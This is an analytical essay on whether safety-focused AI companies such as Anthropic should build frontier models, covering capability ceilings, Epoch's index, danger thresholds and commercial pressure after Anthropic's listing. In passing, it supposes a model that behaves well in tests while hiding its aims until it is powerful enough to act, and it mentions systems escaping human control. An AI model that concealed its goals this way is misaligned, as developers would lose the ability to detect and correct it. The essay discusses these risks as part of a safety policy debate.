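# Whether safety-focused AI developers should stay at the capability frontier if AI capability has a low or a high ceiling

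## What the frontier and a capability ceiling are

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) also say that AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. A company that believes this and can build such systems has roughly three options. It can build the best model, it can build one slightly weaker than the best, or it can build none and instead study other companies' models or campaign for laws. Which option reduces the danger most depends in part on how much more capable AI can become, which nobody knows. If progress stops soon, competitors will catch up with the leader whatever the leader does. If progress continues far past human ability, the company that gets there first may gain much more than those that follow, and its mistakes may also do more harm.

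A safety-focused developer is a company that builds advanced AI and says that reducing catastrophic risk is a main reason it exists. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders said they wanted advanced AI to benefit all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to work at the cutting edge of capability to have much effect on how AI changed society. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on the most capable systems as a major reason the company exists. In June 2024, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and others founded Safe Superintelligence and announced that it would make only one product, a safe AI system far more capable than humans.

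A developer can build a frontier model without releasing it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which implies that the company had been ahead of them for a while.

### Measuring the frontier

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of the next developer, measured in months or in capability. Both definitions need a measure of capability. A single test is a poor measure because most models from 2023 would score near zero on a test hard enough to distinguish between models from 2026.

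The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI maintains, gets round this by combining many tests, or benchmarks. Each benchmark has a curve that relates a model's general capability to the score one would expect from it. In its simplest form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. Epoch estimates these quantities together, from models that have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, so nobody has to decide by hand which test is hard.

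Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. As with chess ratings, there is no highest possible score. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but it need not mean an equal change in everything else that matters. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in skilled-human time) that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

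The frontier now stands at about 174 on Epoch's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached that score on its release on 9 November 2026, against 169 for the previous record-holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but trailed it by three points on a rival index from Artificial Analysis. Small differences deserve little weight because Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 has 157.7 in an earlier table from Epoch AI and 160 in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*, which lists the best score of any model as 173 rather than 174.

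In the same table, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering.

Leads have been short. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year from March 2023, and that the next-longest stay at the top, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The size of a lead doesn't exactly determine how long it lasts. Fable 5.2 led by five points, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year, but OpenAI closed the gap sooner, presumably because its next model was already well advanced.

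Companies further back trail by months. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July 2026, a level that OpenAI had passed by early March. The gap looks a little longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, judge that the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) matches the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. The true gaps may be wider, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to benchmarks, and because a public index excludes models that the leading companies have built but not released.

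### Why a full score is not a ceiling

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest tier of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems for testing models. Among models released in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5% on the current version, GPT-5 Pro 20% and GPT-5.2 32%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scored 56%. Claude Fable 5 followed in June with 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The best score is now 100%.

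On a chart of that one test, scores rise steeply and then flatten as they approach 100%, even if the models keep improving. For example, on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.3, the formula above gives a model at 150 on the index a score of 50%, rising to 95% at 160, 99.8% at 170 and 99.99% at 180. Each model is ten points more capable than the one before, but the score rises by 45 percentage points, then by less than 5, then by about a quarter of a point. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer be used to tell a very good model from a better one.

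AI models clearly still had room to improve when they had exhausted the mathematics tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Evidence for a real ceiling would require successive models, trained with more computing power and better methods, to stop improving on tests where they were still far from a full score.

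### What could stop the rise

A capability ceiling is the level beyond which AI systems stop becoming more capable, or beyond which greater capability stops giving them more practical power. This definition covers three situations, which have different consequences for the leading developer.

One kind of ceiling is a limit on ability itself. No program can play noughts and crosses better than perfectly, however much its makers spend, and present methods of building AI might have a comparable limit across most kinds of work. Guesses about where that limit lies have a poor record so far. Anthropic listed five "walls" that in 2019 seemed as if they might slow or halt progress: multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), logical reasoning, speed of learning, the transfer of skills between tasks, and long-term memory. By March 2023 the company considered several of them overcome,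 including multimodality and logical reasoning. That was the judgment of a company that had bet on rapid progress, and overcoming some walls does not show that the others will be overcome. If such a limit exists, it applies to everyone who uses the same methods, so the leader's advantage disappears as the others reach it.

Progress could also level off while better systems remain possible, if the next step would cost more than anyone will pay or need more data, chips or electricity than anyone can get. The clearest figures are for computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Anthropic argued in 2023 that spending had plenty of room to grow, since training a leading model cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. Unlike a limit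 on ability, this kind of plateau would end with a cheaper training method or a new generation of chips, though it might end for one company before the rest.

Ability might also keep growing while its effects do not. Much valuable work depends on steps that greater ability cannot speed up, such as running a clinical trial, building a factory or getting a regulator's approval. A leader could then stay ahead on every test but gain little from it. Hong's result fits this possibility but is weak evidence for it, because models can also fail at ordinary work when they lack particular abilities that the index measures badly. Zvi describes the same gap in *AI #197*, though only as one user's impression. He found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness.

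### The danger threshold and the three cases

A ceiling's height matters only relative to two other levels, one of which is the level of present models. Suppose that AI can never score above 190 on Epoch's index. With the record at 174 and rising 14 points a year, the leader would reach that ceiling in about fourteen months. A competitor six months behind and improving at the same rate would reach it six months later, and the lead would then be gone. If the record were 100 instead, developers could compete for the lead for more than six years before the leader reached the same ceiling.

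The other level is the danger threshold, above which a misused or uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where it lies on any index, but developers have tried to describe something like it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level and a higher Critical level for each of several kinds of risk. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes safety documentation that rates the later GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement. It is therefore more accurate to think of several danger thresholds, one for each route to catastrophe. A company's label is also a judgement about what a model could do, and the company may have set the threshold well below the point of catastrophe, or above it.

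Thresholds also depend on the world's defences. In an offline experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. If fixes reached users faster, the same model could do less harm.

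Suppose first that the ceiling is low, meaning not far above the best present systems, and lies below the danger threshold. The best models improve a little more and stop, and nobody can build a system capable of causing a catastrophe. Fraud, lost jobs and other harms remain, but the risk that safety-focused developers were founded to address is gone, so their rank among developers matters mostly to their customers and shareholders. This case may no longer apply to cybersecurity, if OpenAI's Critical level does mark the point where catastrophe becomes possible.

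If the ceiling is low but above the threshold, dangerous systems arrive, and followers have them soon after the leaders do. A cautious leader cannot keep such a capability to itself for long, but it can affect how long the others take to catch up and how far defences, safety methods and law have advanced by then. The Firefox experiment is a modest example of the problem, since anyone can download GLM 5.3 and its developer cannot recall it.

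A high ceiling is one so far above human ability that it constrains no decision in the coming years. Developers pass the threshold and keep going. The leader doesn't have to wait while the followers catch up, so a lead can persist, and it can widen if the leader's AI systems help build their successors. Being in front then brings more influence, but it also means handling systems that nobody has handled before. A ceiling between the two extremes would act like a high one until the leaders came close to it, and like a low one afterwards.

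### Height and speed

How high a ceiling is and how fast developers approach it are separate questions. Developers could reach a low ceiling within a year if progress is fast, while slow progress towards a high one could leave decades for safety work. Trend lines measure speed, and they may not show that a ceiling is near until shortly before progress slows, because until then the curve can look much like one that will keep rising.

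Epoch AI estimates that its index grew about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. More recent results suggest that growth may have sped up again. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and growth of 14 points a year from there would reach about 167 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 is seven points above that, or half a year ahead of the trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

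METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, summarized the results. According to its summary, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year since, on the company's own version of the index. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, or 1.4 times when METR adds other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

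The same figures fit both a one-time jump to a faster pace and a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following twelve months. This is evidence against a shortage causing a plateau within that year, but a later plateau remains possible. If the ceiling is low, faster progress only means reaching it sooner. At 29 points a year, capability would reach the imaginary ceiling of 190 in less than seven months instead of fourteen, if the two versions of the index match.

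## The case for building at the frontier

One argument for building the most capable models to make AI safer is that researchers cannot learn to control powerful AI without powerful AI to study. The other is that other companies will build it anyway, so a cautious company does more good by joining them than by standing aside. Anthropic has made both arguments at length. Its statements explain why it chose this strategy, but the company profits if people accept them.

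### Why safety research might need large models

In 2023, Anthropic argued that safety research should be mostly experimental because theory alone is a poor guide to AI. For example, researchers long thought, on theoretical grounds, that neural networks might get stuck in local minima, settings that no small change can improve although much better ones exist. They did not foresee adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool a network.

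Researchers could still run their experiments on small, cheap models. Anthropic gave four reasons why that would not be enough:

- Many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. A model too weak to deceive its developers is little help in learning to catch one that can.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. A model that can't spot a bad argument will fail at both, which is no evidence about how a better model would do.
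- Models and safety methods change with scale, so researchers need to follow the changes as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only large models could provide it.

Sending questions to another company's model and receiving answers through an API would not be enough either. Anthropic said it had to develop models itself to study their internal workings and retrain them. It also wanted to be able to put new safety research into real systems quickly.

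These reasons don't all require the best model in existence. The points about near-human dangers and about methods require a model above some level of capability, which models behind the frontier reach in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. If he is right, the best models of 2023 were too weak for much of the research that justified building them, and today's models could keep safety researchers busy for a long time even if nobody built a stronger one. Anthropic could answer that it couldn't have built today's models without building the earlier ones. Amodei now argues for slower progress,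 partly so that researchers have time to use the models they already have.

Researchers do need the newest models to study how models change as they grow and to prove that a dangerous model is dangerous. Even for this research, Anthropic said it did not plan to train deception and other harmful traits into models capable of serious harm. It planned to use small models that could do little damage.

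Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research on large models might hasten the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution might leave the most safety-minded researchers with systems far behind the frontier. As one precaution, it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. The company now describes the same dilemma to investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* describes a share prospectus in which Anthropic says that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, but that more powerful AI is more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways.

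### Three scenarios of difficulty

How much this research matters depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic declined to guess and described three scenarios instead.

In the optimistic scenario, existing safety methods are already largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic said its own actions would then matter much less, because a catastrophic safety failure would be unlikely whatever it did. Its work would help useful applications arrive sooner and reduce everyday harms, and it might turn to advising policymakers on problems such as widespread automation and shifts in international power.

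Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario, where catastrophe is a real possibility but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In that scenario, Anthropic would try to identify the dangers and spread safe ways of training powerful systems.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence that safety methods fail and to raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the problem were nearly hopeless, the aim might be to halt AI progress while safety research continued.

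The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios may be hard to tell apart. A model that behaves well in very hard tests might be safe, or it might be hiding its aims until it is powerful enough to act on them. Anthropic's main hope of distinguishing the two was mechanistic interpretability, working out what a network is computing by examining its internals. Anthropic said that until there is enough evidence to rule out the pessimistic scenario, people should act on the assumption that it may be true.

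That principle is uncomfortable for a company that is training its next model. If the pessimistic scenario is true, the company is working towards a system that nobody should build, and it relies on itself to notice in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promised in November that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to find out, and then stop, if it can't.

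Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, has been more specific, though only about his own view. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would consider what a pause could achieve and what competitors were likely to do before deciding. A pause might persuade governments and other companies that the danger was serious, or they might laugh and carry on.

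### If others will build it anyway

According to the replacement argument, a cautious company that leaves the frontier gives up its place to a less cautious one. Amodei applies the argument to countries. He wrote in September that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Karnofsky's version, set out for 80,000 Hours, is mainly about companies. He thinks Anthropic's competitors would welcome its exit because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire ambitious people more easily. Even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, but he thinks this small delay would not justify losing safety-minded people. He also rejects the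 common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to hold back together but each races for fear of the others. He thinks too many developers would race even if the rest held back.

The argument's most basic premise is that somebody will build dangerous AI regardless. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes what makes money. This conflicts with Karnofsky's position less than it might seem to, because governments can restrain every company at once, while a company that leaves the frontier restrains only itself. Karnofsky also believes that the risk cannot become very low without government policy. The premise therefore holds only while governments leave companies free to race.

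The argument also assumes that one company's restraint has little effect on the rest. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, suggested that this was less true around 2019 to 2021, when the field had few companies and their leaders were more worried. One company's decision to slow down might have prompted the others to do the same. Karnofsky agreed that an exit ten years earlier would have gained more time, though still a moderate amount, and said that people would have had less use for it. His concession weakens the argument as a defence of founding Anthropic in 2021, when the field was less crowded, though the argument may still be a good reason to stay in 2025.

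Wiblin also suggested that rival leaders might privately want to slow down. Karnofsky replied that he would be very surprised if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or China's developers. There is now a little evidence against his view. Karpf notes that both Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably when Amodei proposed slowing the frontier. Praise doesn't commit them to anything, but it suggests that some competitors might accept limits that applied to everyone.

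The premise about authoritarian powers is weaker when only one American company is deciding whether to leave the frontier, because other American companies would be the first to benefit. The Chinese model Kimi K3 matched an earlier OpenAI score on Epoch's index after about four months. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has ways to manage the threat from China.

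The cautious company must also remain cautious while it competes. Karnofsky calls this a thin line to walk, and he told Wiblin that competition might well come to take up nearly all of Anthropic's resources. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. Anthropic has since done more to slow down than that reading implies. It delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

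Finally, the good that the company does must outweigh any speed that it adds to the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers are equally likely to be first past the danger threshold. A careless developer in that position has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 5% chance. If one of the five is careful, the total risk is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10% = 9%

If the careful company leaves and the other four divide its share, the total risk is 10%, so staying lowers it by one percentage point. But if the company's presence makes the others hurry and raises their risk to 12%, the total becomes 10.6%, and the company should have left. If its example instead lowers their risk to 8%, the total falls to 7.4%. With these numbers, the company's own carefulness matters less than its effect on the others.

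### The race to the top

Amodei calls a good effect on everyone else a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. He says in Part 2 that this means showing that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success, and then putting competitors that do without them at a disadvantage. It does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed public analyses of risk can help society oversee the whole industry.

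Hiring is the mechanism Amodei describes most concretely. Many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media create similar pressure.

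This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism and thinks its effects are usually good. He worries, though, that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead competitors about how much that practice matters. The mechanism also presumably works best for practices that applicants can see from outside. A competitor that loses recruits over a published safety policy can publish one too, whether or not it changes much else.

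Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz emphasises this point because a company that could have the same effect from second or joint first place has less reason to push the frontier forward. He also considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so he thinks that drawing competitors towards it doesn't justify drawing them into a race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Amodei's concession makes the race to the top a better argument for being a major AI company than for having the best model. How strongly it supports having the best model depends on how much influence a company loses by being second, which neither writer estimates.

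### Karnofsky's successful, careful lab

Karnofsky had made a more conditional case two years before he spoke to Wiblin. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) lists a successful, careful AI lab as one of four ways to reduce the risk, along with alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

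He thought such a lab could do some good by being moderately competitive. It could earn money for safety research, work out security and governance practices for others to copy, and let people who worry about alignment gain experience they could later use elsewhere, including in government. It could keep its contribution to the race small by never releasing anything more advanced than other labs had already released. Anthropic held back its first Claude in roughly this spirit. But Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's index when it came out, so the company no longer follows this precaution.

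The lab could do much more good with a lead of several months. If it had the first systems of roughly human ability, it could set large numbers of them to work on alignment research and on demonstrating risks before anyone else caught up. Public models have rarely had leads that long.

Karnofsky called this the trickiest of his proposals and the one with the largest downside. An AI lab can do almost unlimited harm, and he saw no foolproof way for outsiders to tell whether its leaders deserve trust. He noted that until AI is dangerous enough to threaten human survival, a lab can nearly always argue that it must move fast and raise money now to do good later.

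By 2025, he was more confident. He told 80,000 Hours that he had once doubted whether a company could compete at the frontier and also put safety first, but that Anthropic was managing it so far. He thinks talented people join because they want to work on safety, and their talent gives the company room to spend on it. The company can then make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to adopt. He compares this with solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal. He gives the example of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder for users to trick a model into giving forbidden help. A more burdensome measure, such as waiting a year before training the next model, would be much harder to spread this way.

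### What the case assumes about ceilings

In 2023, Anthropic expected progress to continue "rather than stall or plateau", largely because of growth in computing power. It estimated that most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, came from using about 250 times more computation. It guessed that the best models of 2023 used 50 times more than GPT-3, and it expected a further 1,000-fold increase over the next five years. If capability kept rising with computation as before, the next jump would be significantly larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Many people at the company thought such a jump could bring human-level performance on most tasks.

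Anthropic formally concluded only that broadly human-level AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving within a decade. That was enough for its purposes, since a one-in-ten chance of something so consequential is worth preparing for. Anthropic allowed that progress might slow or halt, but said little about what it would do if that happened. Its three scenarios concern how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, on the assumption that somebody will be able to build it. They therefore don't cover a slowdown or halt, even though a ceiling below the danger threshold would prevent catastrophe even if alignment were impossible.

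Karnofsky's hope for a lead could hold even if the ceiling is near human level, because a company could run so many systems of that ability at once. He thinks even a few months with such systems could produce millions of person-years of work. A ceiling near human level would still weaken his case if it let competitors catch up before the leader had used those months.

The race to the top could work at any level of capability, since it relies on recruits, customers and reputation. But if the ceiling is high, AI systems are more likely to take over most of the research at AI companies. Companies would then depend less on human recruits, so candidates would have less power to change what a company does by turning down a job.

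## The case for staying out

Critics who think a safety-focused developer should stay away from the frontier give four reasons. Building more capable AI may do more harm than any safety work can undo. Commercial pressure may change what the company is willing to do. The company's good reputation may make others feel free to build. The company may also end up opposing a general halt. Someone could accept some of these arguments and reject others, as a person who thinks alignment is easy could still worry about commercial pressure.

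### Capability as the main product

A frontier company exists to make and sell capable models, and safety research is a smaller part of the business. Critics argue that if nobody knows how to align a superhuman system, bringing one closer does harm that partial safety work cannot offset. A technique that works on today's models is little help if it fails on the first system that could escape human control.

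Safety work and capabilities work also overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Engineers can treat a test for dangerous capabilities as a score to improve. Interpretability research might reveal ways to train models more cheaply. Critics therefore expect much of a frontier company's safety work to speed up development of its next model or make that model easier to justify.

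Some people inside these companies agree that alignment is far from solved. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. The number is one person's guess, but Hubinger is well placed to know whether a plan exists. In *What Dario Amodei Misses in The Adolescence*, Harlan Stewart told Liron Shapira on Shapira's interview show *Doom Debates* that it was "insane" to go ahead without techniques for reliably controlling superintelligence.

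How long alignment takes also matters. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that it needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the one before, so hiring more researchers would not speed it up. A company releasing a stronger model every few months could not finish such research in time. It would have to be willing to pause for ten years or more, and the essay asks whether Anthropic's culture is prepared for that.

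The best reply is that if a safety-focused company stayed out, competitors would build the same systems a few months later, and the world would lose the company's safety research. Even critics who advise against working at Anthropic and Google DeepMind credit the two companies with a significant share of the world's interpretability research.

In a 2022 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used invented dates to ask whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to reach it in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably use whatever safety methods existed by then, even if they took time and money. Facebook would have four more years of research to draw on, but its chief executive had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Alexander added that the real dates might be 2030 and 2060, and that thirty extra years could transform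 alignment research.

The reply is therefore strongest if one company's absence would delay AI progress only slightly and imperfect safety methods still help. If alignment needs decades, the careful company's methods would probably fail too, so its carefulness matters much less. But its absence would not delay AI by decades unless others also stopped. If alignment does take that long, the argument supports a halt for everyone more strongly than one company's exit.

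### The pressure of money

In *Anthropic*, a page of notes from April 2023, Matuschak objected that Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* did not discuss anyone's incentives. He thought that founders, funders, employees, former employees and the organisation as a whole would all face enormous incentives to accelerate. In his view, if Anthropic claimed that it would resist these incentives, it needed to explain how.

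He also quoted a member of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, who described Anthropic's plan as being "the good guys" who have a say when AI becomes dangerous. The plan depends on trusting the company's leaders. The writer could judge their character only slightly better than that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that invested in Anthropic before collapsing in a fraud.

Incentives can influence a developer's decisions even when everyone involved is honest. A founder may need to raise money, an employee may own shares, and a large customer may be about to switch to a competitor. Each decision to release a little sooner can look reasonable, even to people who would have refused the whole series if someone had proposed it at the start.

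Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 makes it possible to examine these pressures separately. The company and a few existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion.

New shareholders can exert little pressure through their votes. Anthropic's seven founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance profit against both the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference this makes with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argues that Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's high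 offer even if they distrusted him, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

The founders' own money is a stronger source of pressure. They own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a first-day rise that would have added about $25 billion to that. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which weakens the personal motive, but they still have a reason to want more money to give to good causes.

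Customers can also leave a company that falls behind. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can leave at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers slow by the company's standards. He attributes this partly to Anthropic's weaker models that quarter and to an impressive competitor from OpenAI. If he is right, a company loses sales even when it trails the leader only briefly.

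The largest pressure may come from computing. The Korea Times puts Anthropic's commitments at nearly $900 billion. The Los Angeles Times counts roughly $500 billion in deals that the company cannot cancel, some lasting ten years. Spread evenly over ten years, $500 billion would be $50 billion a year, or about 75% of Anthropic's annual revenue if every quarter matched the third quarter's $16.8 billion. The real schedule is surely less even, but a company with such bills needs revenue to keep growing, and better models are the obvious way to get it.

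### Who could hold Anthropic to its purpose

Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust generally elects a majority of the board, but according to Boston 25 News, it chooses only three of the seven directors directly. Shareholders choose another three, and the founders hold most of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Gadinis thinks the trust may therefore be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

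This arrangement protects the company's purpose much better from outside investors than from the founders. Lightcone's objection still largely stands, because the public has to trust a handful of people. The Los Angeles Times compares Anthropic's stated purpose with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Seven years after Google went public, the Federal Trade Commission accused it of using deception to violate consumers' privacy, and Google settled without admitting wrongdoing. Anthropic's purpose has legal force, unlike a motto, but the company has wide freedom to decide what benefits humanity.

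Anthropic's best reply is that money also helps it resist pressure to release models too soon. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems were safe, and not to bend to "either business or political pressure". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company would receive about $79.4 billion from the sale. Mowshowitz counts another $131 billion already on hand. With no revenue and no other costs, Anthropic could use the combined sum to cover about four years of payments at $50 billion a year, or a little over two years at $90 billion. It can therefore afford to delay a model, but it's unclear whether it would, and Amodei's promise has not yet been severely tested. Sarah Kreps, a professor of technology policy, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when public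 benefit becomes costly.

A stock listing also forces Anthropic to disclose more. Gadinis thinks investors' questions could be as powerful a check as the formal structure. Outsiders would learn most about matters that affect revenue, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Investors have less reason to ask whether a research team had enough time to study an unreleased model.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

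On 8 September 2026, ten weeks before the listing, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI just as openly.

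His resignation is weaker evidence that Anthropic has already drifted. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

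Coxon's account also suggests that money is only part of the problem. In his post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates at length, he writes that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the risks, while those at Anthropic understand them well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He told Mills that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and could help justify pushing ahead. A trust with no financial interest might not correct this, because its trustees could share the same belief.

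### What would count as drift

Drift means that commercial pressure has changed a company's decisions about safety. Rapid growth and a high share price do not show this, since a careful company can also sell a good product. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that competitive pressure could pull it away from its mission, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. This proves little either way, because companies routinely tell investors about every risk their lawyers can think of.

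A single change of policy is also ambiguous, because leaders can change their minds for good reasons. Anthropic, for example, has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules that tie its safeguards to its models' capabilities, and people disagree about whether it once promised not to advance the frontier. A pattern of changes is more informative. If a company's revisions nearly always make it easier to compete, and it announces them quietly or not at all, commercial pressure becomes the more likely explanation.

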